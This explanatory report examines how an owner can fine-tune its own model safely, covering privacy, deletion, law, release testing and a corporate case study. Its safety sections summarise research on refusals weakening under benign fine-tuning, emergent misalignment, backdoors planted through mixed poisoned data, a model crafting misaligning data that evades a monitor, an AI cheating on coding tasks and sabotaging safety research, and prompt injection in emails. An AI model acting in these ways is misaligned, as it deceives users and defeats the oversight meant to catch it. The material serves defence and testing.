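The method suits work that ends in a file, such as a sales report, because the program can restore the original files and let the model try again. A conversation is harder to rerun because a different first reply would have drawn a different response from the customer, and the shop can't know what she would have said. The shop could still let the model retry a single reply and judge each attempt against the staff correction, as long as the attempts run in a copy of the order system so that they never issue a real refund.

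## Can private knowledge in the weights be kept confidential, corrected and deleted?

A shop that trains and runs its model on its own machines keeps its customers' emails away from outside providers, so those providers can't train their products on the emails. Several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents can read. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), they agreed not to after the regulator told them that such training violates the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

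The Commission was also concerned about people who write to someone whose messages an agent can read, because they probably don't know about the agent. Owning the model doesn't solve that problem, because someone who trains a model on their own inbox also trains it on messages from friends who never agreed to this. Ownership also doesn't control who inside a firm can access the information once it is in the weights.

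### One model, many readers

A document store can check a person's permissions each time they open a file, but this doesn't work for weights, which contain no files. Suppose the shop has 20 employees. All of them are allowed to read its 900 support documents, but only the owner and the bookkeeper are allowed to read its 100 payroll documents. If the shop trains one adapter on all 1,000 documents, a warehouse worker who asks the model what the store manager earns might get the right answer.

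Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) argue in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that filtering the answers can't prevent such leaks. A filter might catch a bank account number, but it would miss a sentence such as "The warehouse pay rise has been put off until March", because it can't tell which documents the sentence came from. They propose instead that a firm give someone a fine-tuned model only if that person is allowed to read every document in its training data. Any leak is then harmless, because the person could already have opened the document.

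| Adapter trained on | Documents | People who may use it | Documents × people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support and payroll | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Support only | 900 | 20 | 18,000 |
| Payroll only | 100 | 2 | 200 |

The last column is one way to choose which adapter to train first, because it favours those that cover many documents and serve many people. Finding the best combination of documents and readers is very slow in a large firm, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. Their program takes each distinct list of permitted readers, collects every document that all of them may read, and adds anyone else who may read the whole collection. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which lets firms fine-tune models on their own documents.

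Splitting the knowledge between adapters makes it harder to answer questions that span them. If the owner asks what a typical return costs in staff time, the support adapter may have been trained on how long a return takes and the payroll adapter on what an hour costs, but neither on both. The shop could train a third adapter on everything for the two people with full access, but with five groups of documents there are 31 possible combinations. It would be simpler to keep wages in a file that the assistant can search only when one of those two people is logged in.

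*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a compromise, which is to train some adapters on the original data and others on masked or deliberately blurred versions. For each request, the software uses an access key to choose which adapters to load. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that separate adapters scale poorly when permissions change. Withdrawing one person's access is easy, because the software can stop loading the adapter for them. But if the shop restricts a document after training, it has to retrain every adapter trained on that document.

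Customers have the fewest permissions, so under the same rule the shop can train its public assistant only on material that every customer is allowed to read. This excludes emails that contain other people's addresses.

Retrieval can also leak confidential information. If an employee uses an assistant to answer a customer's email, the assistant may search with the employee's permissions and put something confidential in the reply. Bhatt and colleagues showed that a malicious sender can cause this with instructions hidden in the email, even when a person reviews the messages. The software should therefore retrieve only documents that both the employee and the customer may read.

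### Getting training text back out

The likelihood of a leak depends partly on how often a detail appears in the training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four small models, with each detail appearing between 1 and 50 times. They trained LoRA adapters for three passes, then gave each model the text just before a detail and checked whether it produced the detail.

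The table shows how many copies it took before a model output at least half the details. Clipping limits the influence of each training example, and differential privacy also adds random noise.

| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

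VaultGemma's developer had used differential privacy in its original training, which may explain why it gave away less here.

This was a severe test, because the training task taught the models to output private details and the attacker knew the exact words before each one. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found LoRA highly resistant to extraction, but its attacker started with almost no text and collected whatever the model wrote. A stranger would be in that position, while a former employee with old copies of the shop's emails would be closer to the attacker in Noor and colleagues' test.

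Small owners face a higher risk because they usually train on the same few documents many times. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports almost perfect memorisation after 16 passes, whether the training set had 200 examples or 3,200. Good methods for teaching facts also depend on repetition. Dennis and colleagues trained their adapter on each fact 160 times over eight passes, although in different words. In Noor and colleagues' training, a detail that appeared ten times in the data was repeated only 30 times in total. An adapter that reliably recalls a customer's address for staff will probably recall it for anyone else who can question it.

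Models can reproduce some of their fine-tuning text after a single pass over it. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned models on a million short passages from each of six sources. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. For one 1.4-billion-weight model, the share memorised was 0.015% for general web text, but 4.1% for chatbot conversations and 4.6% for company emails. Much of the memorised text was probably duplicated or standard wording, such as signatures, so the share of passages that gave away a secret would be lower. A tenfold increase in model size multiplied the memorisation rate by 2.5 to 6.8, depending on the source.

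Borkar and colleagues also trained a program to predict which passages a model will memorise, using measurements of the base model such as how much one training step on a passage lowers the model's loss on it. Removing the riskiest passages before training greatly reduced memorisation with almost no drop in quality. The riskiest 1% of passages included more than 90% of those the models went on to memorise in general web text, but less than 10% in chatbot conversations, which are closer to a shop's data.

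Evidence from real records is more mixed. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital reports. People's names appeared in the reports but not in the plans. When given the text leading up to a name and the name's first letter, a 1-billion-weight Llama model produced the right name 25 times before this training and 91 times after it, though both totals covered only 15 different names. With an 8-billion-weight Llama, the number of correct names fell from 83 to 48. The counts before training matter because a model can guess common names without having seen the records.

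In these reports, the number of times a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it. Noor and colleagues used details of the same kind in the same format, which made the effect of repetition easier to see. In real documents, the surrounding text and the task also seem to matter, so an owner can't assume a name is safe because it is rare.

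An attacker can learn whether a record was in the training data without recovering any of its text. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites an attack on LoRA models that could distinguish a training record from an unseen one about 77% of the time. If the shop trained an adapter only on complaints, an attacker could use this method to infer who had probably complained.

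### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. In each training step, the program calculates how each example would change the weights and scales that change down if it exceeds a fixed size. It then sums the changes and adds random noise. The noise hides the contribution of any single example, but the model can still learn patterns that many examples share.

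The formal guarantee compares two datasets, D and D', that differ in one example:

P(result from D) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D') + δ

The result can be anything about the trained model, for example that it completes "You can reach Ana on" with her phone number. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001. Since e^5 is about 148, a leak that has a 0.1% chance without Ana's example could have up to a 14.8% chance with it. This guarantee is weak, but it is an upper limit, and the real risk may be much lower.

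The guarantee also applies to each example separately, rather than to each person. If Ana's number appears in ten examples, the limit for all of them together uses ε = 50, which allows any probability up to 100%. Noor and colleagues extracted nothing from the models trained this way, even when a detail appeared 50 times, but the guarantee doesn't explain why. Their result is experimental and covers only 80 details at that frequency and the attacks they tried. To give each customer a meaningful guarantee, the owner has to limit the combined influence of all that customer's examples.

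The loss of accuracy varied between Noor and colleagues' four models. On the hospital reports, differential privacy cut one measure of leaked names by over 60%, more than any other method Szep and colleagues tried. But training with it was unstable, often took longer, and gave very different results from one run to the next. Some of the models also produced repetitive text.

Bhatt and colleagues doubt that differential privacy can protect a whole department's records. Hiding the combined influence of 100 payroll documents would require so much noise that the adapter would no longer be useful. The method therefore suits learning a style or skill that appears in many customers' conversations. It is a poor fit for an adapter meant to remember one customer's shoe size, because it limits what the model can learn from her data.

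### Correcting and deleting

How hard it is to delete a customer's information depends on where the shop put it.

| Where the information is | How to delete it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Memory file | Remove the line | Summaries, logs and backups that repeat it |
| An adapter for that customer alone | Delete the adapter | Its training examples and saved copies |
| An adapter shared by many customers | Train again from the base model without her examples | Old copies, and text the old version wrote |
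| A shared adapter, without retraining | Machine unlearning or editing | Possibly the information itself |

Even for notes stored outside the weights, *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends rules on how long information is kept and tests to confirm that deletion works.

A separate adapter for each customer makes deletion almost as easy. *Permit* (2026) cites a 2024 system, AdapterSwap, that uses adapters to control access and remove data. But if the shop has merged an adapter into the model and trained the result further, it would have to go back to the last version from before the merge to delete that customer's data.

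The dependable way to delete a customer's data from a shared adapter is to train the adapter again without her examples. Her details can still get back in through study material that paraphrases her emails, or through replay text written by the old version, so the shop needs a record of which customers each training example came from. The GDPR normally requires a firm to respond to a deletion request within a month, so the shop could handle several requests in one training run. It could also divide its customers among ten adapters, so that each request means retraining on only about a tenth of the data.

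Machine unlearning is meant to remove the information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Szep and colleagues tested two methods. One trains the model to match its own earlier probabilities, but with lower ones for private names. The other trains it to prefer text with the names masked. Both balanced privacy and performance more consistently than differential privacy did. But they trained the models on one set of names and tested them on another, so the results show that a model can learn to withhold names in general but don't show whether it can forget a particular customer.

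A correction made with an editor such as MEMIT can also leave the old fact in the weights. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) replaced well-known facts in three models, then searched for a small set of edited weights that would restore the original answers when switched off. Switching off the set they found also made the original answer more probable than the new one for 68% to 82% of facts not used in the search. The edits had produced a strong signal that drew the attention of later layers away from the old fact without erasing it.

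Recovering facts this way requires a copy of the weights, so anyone the shop gives the edited model to could do it, but a customer who can only chat with the assistant couldn't. The facts in this experiment came from the models' original training, and a phone number from a few emails might be easier to erase. But O'Neill and colleagues found traces even of facts that a model seemed to have lost, so a wrong or missing answer doesn't prove that a fact has been deleted.

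### What European law asks of an owner

The main guidance on personal data in trained models is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data protection regulators of EU countries. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because the data may remain "absorbed" in the weights. In its view, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it or get such data in an answer, using means they are reasonably likely to use.

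A model designed to answer questions about people in its training data can't meet this standard, so the GDPR will cover an adapter trained to provide customers' shoe sizes. For other models, regulators decide case by case. They can consider how the firm selected and cleaned its data, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model resisted known attacks. They may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use.

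An owner whose model isn't anonymous needs a legal basis for the training. If a firm relies on its legitimate interests instead of consent, the EDPB expects it to show that it needs the personal data and that the interests of the people concerned don't override its own. The data aren't necessary if a model trained without them would serve the purpose as well. The shop would struggle to justify training on customers' names when it only wants to teach the assistant a friendly tone. Regulators may also ask whether customers knew that their messages would change the assistant for everyone.

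The EDPB suggests further safeguards that can strengthen a firm's case. The firm could wait between collecting data and training, so that people have time to object, and let customers report when the model repeats their data. It should also check the base model, including whether a regulator or court has found that the developer broke data protection law. If the firm's own training was unlawful, a regulator can order it to delete some of the data, the whole training set or even the model, though the regulator may consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

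The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set out more detailed rules on anonymity. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. For example, if a model's answer mentions "the customer who returned three pairs of red boots in May", an outsider may be unable to identify her, but the shop's staff can look her up.

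The draft also explains how to tell whether an inference about someone depends on their own data. The firm can produce the result with and without the person's records, and if the inference works only with them, it depends on that person's data. For a model, this means training two versions, which is practical for a small adapter but expensive for a large model.

Removing names may not be enough to keep personal data confidential. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. Internal reports show that it has six engineers, five of whom form a team that costs €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. An adapter trained only on payroll totals could reveal a salary in the same way.

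The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, cover only data collected from websites. Their advice to filter out personal data before training, or replace it with invented details, would work equally well for a shop's emails.

### Tracing an answer to its source

If a customer disputes a 14-day refund period that the assistant found through retrieval, the shop can open the policy page and check its date. Abbas and colleagues value retrieval partly because it leaves evidence that a person can inspect. They also warn that the cited page may be out of date or may not support the answer.

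An answer from the weights has no such trail. The 14 days could come from the policy page, from an employee's mistaken email or from something the base model learned about other shops. The assistant can write "according to our returns policy" in all three cases, because that phrase is generated text too. If the shop trained a separate adapter, it can switch the adapter off and see whether the answer changes. If it does, something in the adapter's training contributed to the answer. To find out which document, the shop would have to retrain once for each likely one, leaving that document out.

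## How can an owner tell that an updated model is still safe to use?

A base model usually comes with evidence about its quality and safety, such as benchmark scores, reports from people who tried to make it misbehave, and sometimes an outside approval. This evidence covers only the weights that were tested. If the shop trains a new adapter on Monday night, nobody has tested the model that answers customers on Tuesday. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a template for the safety document that comes with a model. Under the template, the document's findings apply to one release, and anyone who fine-tunes the model must replace them with new evaluations.

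Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main drawback of continual learning in deployed models is the loss of certification, not the computing time, because any ordinary merge or edit produces a different file from the one that was tested.

### Learning without changing the released file

In-cell learning is meant for models compressed to 4 bits per weight. This compression, called quantization, rounds each weight to one of 16 levels and stores a code for the level, plus a scale shared by a block of weights. Suppose the scale is 0.1 and three neighbouring levels are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, representing weights of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Every original weight between 0.025 and 0.035 then has the same code. This interval is the weight's cell, and training can move the weight within it without changing the code.

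1. The program works out each weight's cell from the released file and leaves a margin of 1% at both ends. In the example, 0.0251 to 0.0349 remains.
2. It calculates the room, which is the distance from the stored value to the nearer end. Here it is 0.0049.
3. It trains two thin matrices, as in LoRA, but passes their product through tanh, a function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1:

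   W = Ŵ + M × tanh(s × BAᵀ)

Ŵ is the released weight, M is the room and s is a fixed constant. If tanh gives 0.6, the weight becomes 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.0049 = 0.03294. After training, the program rounds every weight again with the released scales and checks that each code matches the file. The owner distributes the two thin matrices as a separate file, and deleting that file restores the released model exactly.

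Liu and colleagues divide their case into eight claims. They prove one, measure six and leave one open.

| Claim | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model still works when its weights move within their cells | Measured | Small random moves raised perplexity from 11.34 to 11.39 |
| The updated weights round back to the released file | Measured | All 6.9 billion weights matched in each of six checks |
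| Training can't push a weight out of its cell | Proved | tanh always stays between −1 and 1 |
| The cells can hold new knowledge | Measured | Models learned 83–99% of a set of real facts |
| The model can use that knowledge | Measured | It answered 78–88% of obscure questions that the released model had missed |
| An owner can estimate how much more a model can learn | Measured, roughly | Software libraries it barely knew added 10.7 points, one it knew better only 2.7 |
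| Rounding the updated weights into a new file makes room again | Measured | Each new file cost about 0.8 points on general tests |
| An owner can repeat this without limit | Open | Over nine rounds the scales grew by a third and hadn't levelled off |

The proof assumes that the computer stores the weights precisely enough and keeps the released scales. In practice, each of two long runs ended with one weight out of 1.4 billion outside its cell. The room for further updates also runs out. In sequences of tasks on a small model, each task left 78% to 85% of the room that remained before it. At 80% per task, only about a third is left after five tasks. When the room runs out, the owner has to issue a new file, which needs new approval.

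The updated model also doesn't keep its approval just because the file is unchanged, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It answers questions using the moved weights. Over a cycle of six tasks, an 8-billion-weight model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task, but its score on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, fell by 13.7 points. The abstract reports two runs of this cycle, while the limitations section still says that every sequence ran once. The experiments taught only facts, so they don't show whether a model can learn a style or skill this way.

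An ordinary LoRA adapter also leaves the released file unchanged if the owner keeps the adapter separate. Unlike an ordinary adapter, the cells limit how far each weight can move. When the researchers forced ordinary updates into the cells, the updates did less damage to the prediction of unrelated text in all 16 runs that had trained successfully. But the research software takes twice as long to answer as the base model. A separate adapter would be good enough for the shop, which would have to test the result either way.

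### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can undo some of this training even when the new examples are harmless. The effect still occurs in recent models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained 138 versions of eight open-weight models on ordinary instructions, programming tasks, school mathematics or medical exam questions. Of these versions, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the model they were trained from.

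The table shows the share of harmful requests with which four of the models complied. Each range covers several datasets and repeated runs.

| Model | Before | LoRA, instructions and programming | LoRA, mathematics and medical exams | Full fine-tuning, instructions and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% | 54–84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 1.4–3.8% | 41–71% |
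| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 22–28% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% | Not tested |

An owner can't judge safety by the type of data alone, because training on mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in another model, OLMo-2-13B. Runs with the same model and data but different random starting values also differed by up to 26 points, so a recipe that produced a safe model once may not do so again.

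Much of the damage came early. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after 25 of 200 training steps. At eight examples per step, that is 200 examples, which the shop could easily collect in a few weeks. The shop's examples would also resemble the instruction data more than the mathematics data, because staff replies nearly always try to give customers what they ask for.

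Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 models. At the last token before the answer, the gap between the two kinds had shrunk to 38% of its original size in the typical weakened model, compared with 87% in the others. The weakened models still contained the information about harm but refused less. An owner therefore has to test the model's answers, because a check of the activations at the end of the request would have passed all 84 weakened models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take speech as input.

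Owners can repair safety damage caused by fine-tuning. In *SafeGene* (2026), fine-tuning for ordinary tasks raised the average success rate of harmful requests from 32.2% to 39.9% across five model families. A reusable safety adapter then lowered it to 28.4% without changing accuracy on the tasks. Owners can also mix examples of refusals into their training data. *SafeTune* (2026) presents a software library for measuring and repairing such damage but leaves open whether repairs survive repeated fine-tuning, so an owner who updates a model every week can't assume that repairs will last.

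Safety tests can mislead. Owners often have another model judge whether an answer is harmful, and *Lost in Refusal* (2026) examines how far such judges can be trusted when the model being tested has been fine-tuned on harmless data in different languages. It cites earlier findings that models are less safe in languages with less training data and that fine-tuning affects safety unevenly across languages. A shop that serves customers in German and Polish should test in both languages and have a speaker of each read a sample of the answers.

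### Narrow training can change conduct broadly

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, a worse problem than weakened refusals, in which training on one task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The model might give dangerous advice or express hostility to people. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found this in models they had trained to put security holes in code without telling the user.

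Control experiments suggest that the apparent intent behind the examples matters. According to *Emergent Misalignment*, a recorded talk about the finding, training on secure code caused no misalignment, and training on insecure code caused almost none when the user in the examples had asked for it and given a reason. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, so an owner who tests only refusals could miss the problem.

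Small models can also become misaligned, as can models updated through small adapters. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes new datasets that made small models misaligned 40% of the time, compared with 6% in earlier work. The effect appeared in a model with half a billion weights, and a single rank-1 LoRA adapter could produce it.

A model can learn general bad conduct from examples of one narrow fault. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that learning the general conduct fits the training data better than learning only the narrow fault, and is less sensitive to small changes in the model. They got a model to learn only the narrow fault by adding a KL penalty to the loss. The same kind of penalty protects old skills during replay, so replay might also help limit the effect of bad examples, although nobody has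 shown this for an owner's routine updates.

For the shop, the most likely source of trouble is an employee who habitually misleads customers, for example by telling them that faulty shoes can't be returned. Training on such replies would teach the model to deceive customers about refunds and might make it less honest elsewhere. Trouble could also come from rewards that a model can earn by cheating. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the original finding, described an Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase.

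How models behave after repeated updates is less clear. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) points out that most studies follow a model only from good conduct to bad. They provide little evidence on whether it fully recovers after further training, or what happens if it alternates between the two.

### Training data that arrives from use

Anyone who can write to the shop's assistant can put text into its future training data. Two studies from late 2026 show why screening each example and removing the bad ones isn't a sufficient defence.

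Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned examples with little or no effect on their own can create a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same kind. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a name. The researchers attribute the effect to the contrast that clean examples provide. If every example of a task contains the trigger, the model has no reason to connect the unusual behaviour with the trigger in particular. Adding similar examples that lack the trigger and show normal behaviour lets the model make that connection.

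An owner therefore can't clear a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone and finding nothing wrong. The test has to use a model trained on the final mixture, including any replay examples. Ordinary test questions may also miss the problem. In one experiment, misaligned answers became more common under instructions like those in the poisoned examples, but not under a normal assistant prompt. The shop should include test questions that resemble each source of its training data, such as web chats, emails and order forms. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that reveal an example's source before mixing the data, but they haven't tested this.

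The experiments used two small language models and an image classifier. The researchers built the poisoned data themselves, so the results don't show how often this happens by accident. Unrelated clean data had a weaker effect or none, so replaying general text is less worrying than replaying similar customer conversations.

The other study tested a screen directly. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would misalign a small research model but pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude, and a stranger writing to the shop wouldn't have the same access to its screening software.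 But the result means that a clean screen can't replace tests of the trained model.

The shop can also reduce what the screen has to catch by training only on replies that staff have approved, limiting how many examples come from one customer, and leaving out stories and role-play, which an assistant that sells shoes doesn't need.

### A release gate

A release gate is a fixed set of checks that a new version of a model must pass before customers can use it. Cursor runs one every few hours, and a small owner can use a simpler gate. The program first saves the new adapter with a record of its base model, training data and settings, so that the version it tests is the one it releases. It then runs four groups of tests.

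| Group | What the shop could ask | Reason to stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| New knowledge | Refund questions in new wordings, with orders from before and after 1 June | The old answer returns, or the model applies 14 days to every order |
| Old skills | Warranties, delivery, general knowledge and arithmetic | The score falls below a limit set in advance |
| Refusals | Harmful requests and requests for other customers' details, in each language | The model complies more often than before |
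| General conduct | Open questions unrelated to shoes, long conversations, and prompts that resemble the training data | The answers become deceptive, hostile or reckless |

The questions must stay out of the training data. The shop should also reserve some for occasional use, because an owner who picks the best of many versions on the same test will partly be picking lucky ones. For the last group, Anthropic's alignment researchers use ordinary safety benchmarks and Petri, a tool that audits a model's behaviour over several turns of conversation.

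If the program compares each version only with the previous one, small losses can add up unnoticed, so it also needs a fixed reference, such as the first version the shop approved. If each nightly update loses 0.5% of a skill, the share left after 30 updates is

0.995³⁰ = 0.86

If each nightly update removed 0.5% of the remaining skill, a score of 80% would fall to 79.6% after the first night and to about 69% after a month. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score by more than a point, so the nightly comparison would almost never reveal a loss of 0.4 points. Comparing with the reference would easily reveal the 11-point loss after a month. After a year, 16% of the skill would be left.

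Asking both versions the same questions makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the new version, tested on 1,000 questions, misses 40 that the old one got right and gets 20 right that the old one missed. Its score has fallen by 2 points. If the two versions had answered different questions, the uncertainty in the difference would be about 1.8 points, and the fall could easily be chance. With the same questions, only the 60 changed answers matter, and the uncertainty is √60 / 1,000, or about 0.8 points, so the fall is probably real.

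Safety tests also need many questions, because a model that sometimes gives harmful answers can pass a short test by chance. If the model gives no harmful answer to 300 requests, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. If it gives none to 30 requests, the rate could be as high as about 10%.

Once a new version passes its tests, a small shop can try it on a few customers first, but this catches only frequent faults. If the shop sends the new version 5% of its 200 daily conversations, the new version handles 70 in a week. A fault that affects one conversation in a hundred has only a 50% chance of appearing in that time. The shop could instead have the new version draft a reply to every customer without sending it, and have staff read the drafts that differ from the replies the old version sent. The fault would then have an 87% chance of occurring on the first day, although someone would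 still have to notice it.

The shop should store the last few approved adapters, each with its instructions and software settings, so it can roll back an update. After a customer asks for their data to be deleted, the shop can't keep older adapters trained on that data, so it may have to roll back to the base model with notes and retrieval.

All of this testing takes time, which is a good reason to update less often. An owner who can test properly only once a week should release new weights at most once a week and put urgent changes in a document.

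### Who is responsible for a modified model?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market. Someone who modifies such a model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens.

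Under the guidelines, it happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission looks at whether the change used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For further training of the same model, that means roughly a third as much text. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the shop would have to train it on 5 trillion, which would take almost 1,400 years at 10 million tokens a night.

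If the owner can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so an 8-billion-weight model would reach the lower threshold after about 700 billion tokens. Yang and colleagues used less than one billion tokens in their training on synthetic text.

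Most owners therefore won't become providers. For those who do, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the documentation duties cover only the modification and the new training data. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the rules authoritatively. The Commission also expects that its approach may change.

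A firm may still have these duties if it only uses the model internally. The guidelines count a model as placed on the market if a firm uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a service to others. They also distinguish the model from the system built around it, so a firm that builds an assistant from someone else's model may be the provider of that assistant and have separate duties for it. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so they don't settle who pays if the assistant gives a customer false information about her rights.

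The computing power used to update a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge reports cases in which fine-tuning on fairly small datasets quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning on 1,600 harmless examples was enough to make Llama 3.1 8B comply with a third or more of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on that many examples takes far less computing power than the Commission's threshold, yet the developer's safety tests no longer apply to the resulting model. An owner can therefore be exempt from the provider's duties even when no one else is in a position to test the updated model.

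## What have companies done with their own models, and what did it cost?

Few companies have published both what they spent on their own model and what they gained from it. The fullest account comes from Thomson Reuters, which sells software and reference material to lawyers and tax advisers and owns the Reuters news agency. On August 24, 2026, it launched Thomson, a model it made by further training an open-weight Qwen model. Thomson's weights change only when the company releases a new version. Nearly all the documented cases involve this kind of periodic retraining. The main exception is Cursor, with its five-hour cycle.

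### Two prices for one model

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Thomson* that computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000. The whole effort cost about $40 million, including staff, legal experts, outside partners and earlier experiments. The smaller figure is roughly what another run would cost a team that already has the data, software and tests, but the larger one is more relevant to a company starting from nothing.

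*What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes a two-year effort by about 30 scientists and engineers. They could draw on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts and several trillion tokens of their company's content. Their final run took 87,842 processor-hours on Nvidia B200s, at about $5 per processor-hour.

| Stage | Purpose | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| Change of values, before the final run | More balanced answers on politically contested subjects | 210 |
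| Further training on 200 billion tokens | Knowledge of law, tax and news | 36,300 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | Format, style and recovery of lost skills | 1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Research with the company's own search tools, accurate citations | 50,500 |

Changing the model's political answers took less than 1% of the time needed to teach it new knowledge. The 200 billion tokens came from a collection of 19 trillion. About a third were from the company's own documents, a third from synthetic texts based on them, and a third from general material for replay.

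Processor hours don't include the cost of moving data. The company kept its data with one cloud provider, which charged for every transfer out, and trained with another. Chen and colleagues estimate that storing copies next to the training machines avoided $1.4 million in transfer charges between February and August 2026. That is three times the cost of the final run, though they note that the company might not have spent this much without the copies.

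The experts' time was also expensive. In *How we built Thomson*, Kardos-Nyheim (2026), who led the start-up whose team built the model, writes that senior lawyers worked full-time for months on lists of what a good answer must contain. He cites a benchmark in which three legal experts marked the same answers out of ten, and their marks deviated by almost two points on average. A model trained on such marks learns a blend of incompatible standards, so the team spent much of its effort getting the experts to mark consistently. The shoe shop would have the same problem if one employee allowed late refunds for regular customers and another never did.

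### Training hard, then going part of the way back

Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters began with simple LoRA fine-tuning, which made the model better at the target tasks but worse at others. When training on the 200 billion tokens, Chen and colleagues tried LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter training. Each reduced the damage but also reduced the learning by about as much. After the later training stages, none of these versions did better on legal or general tests than a model that had skipped the 200 billion tokens.

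They had more success with training every weight at a high learning rate and then merging the result with the earlier version:

w_merged = (1 − α) × w_before + α × w_after

If a weight was 0.50 before training and 0.90 after, an α of 0.3 gives 0.62. The researchers compared four learning rates, four amounts of text and a range of values for α. Long training at a high learning rate, followed by a small α, gave the best combination of new and old skills.

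This seems to contradict Joshi and colleagues, who found that a lower learning rate prevented much of the forgetting. But they taught models narrow tasks from small datasets, whereas Thomson had to learn the contents of a library and then went through two more stages of training that could repair damage. Merging is also easy to try. With a LoRA adapter, the owner only has to multiply the correction BA by α and run the tests again.

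### What the training changed

The table compares Thomson with the Qwen model it came from. It also includes GLM-5.2, a newer open-weight model that Thomson Reuters did not train. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Qwen3.5, before | Thomson | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tasks, average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 |
| Harvey's test of legal agents | 70.6 | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| Tax, average | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 |
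| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 91.0 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | 66.2 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 | 50.4 |
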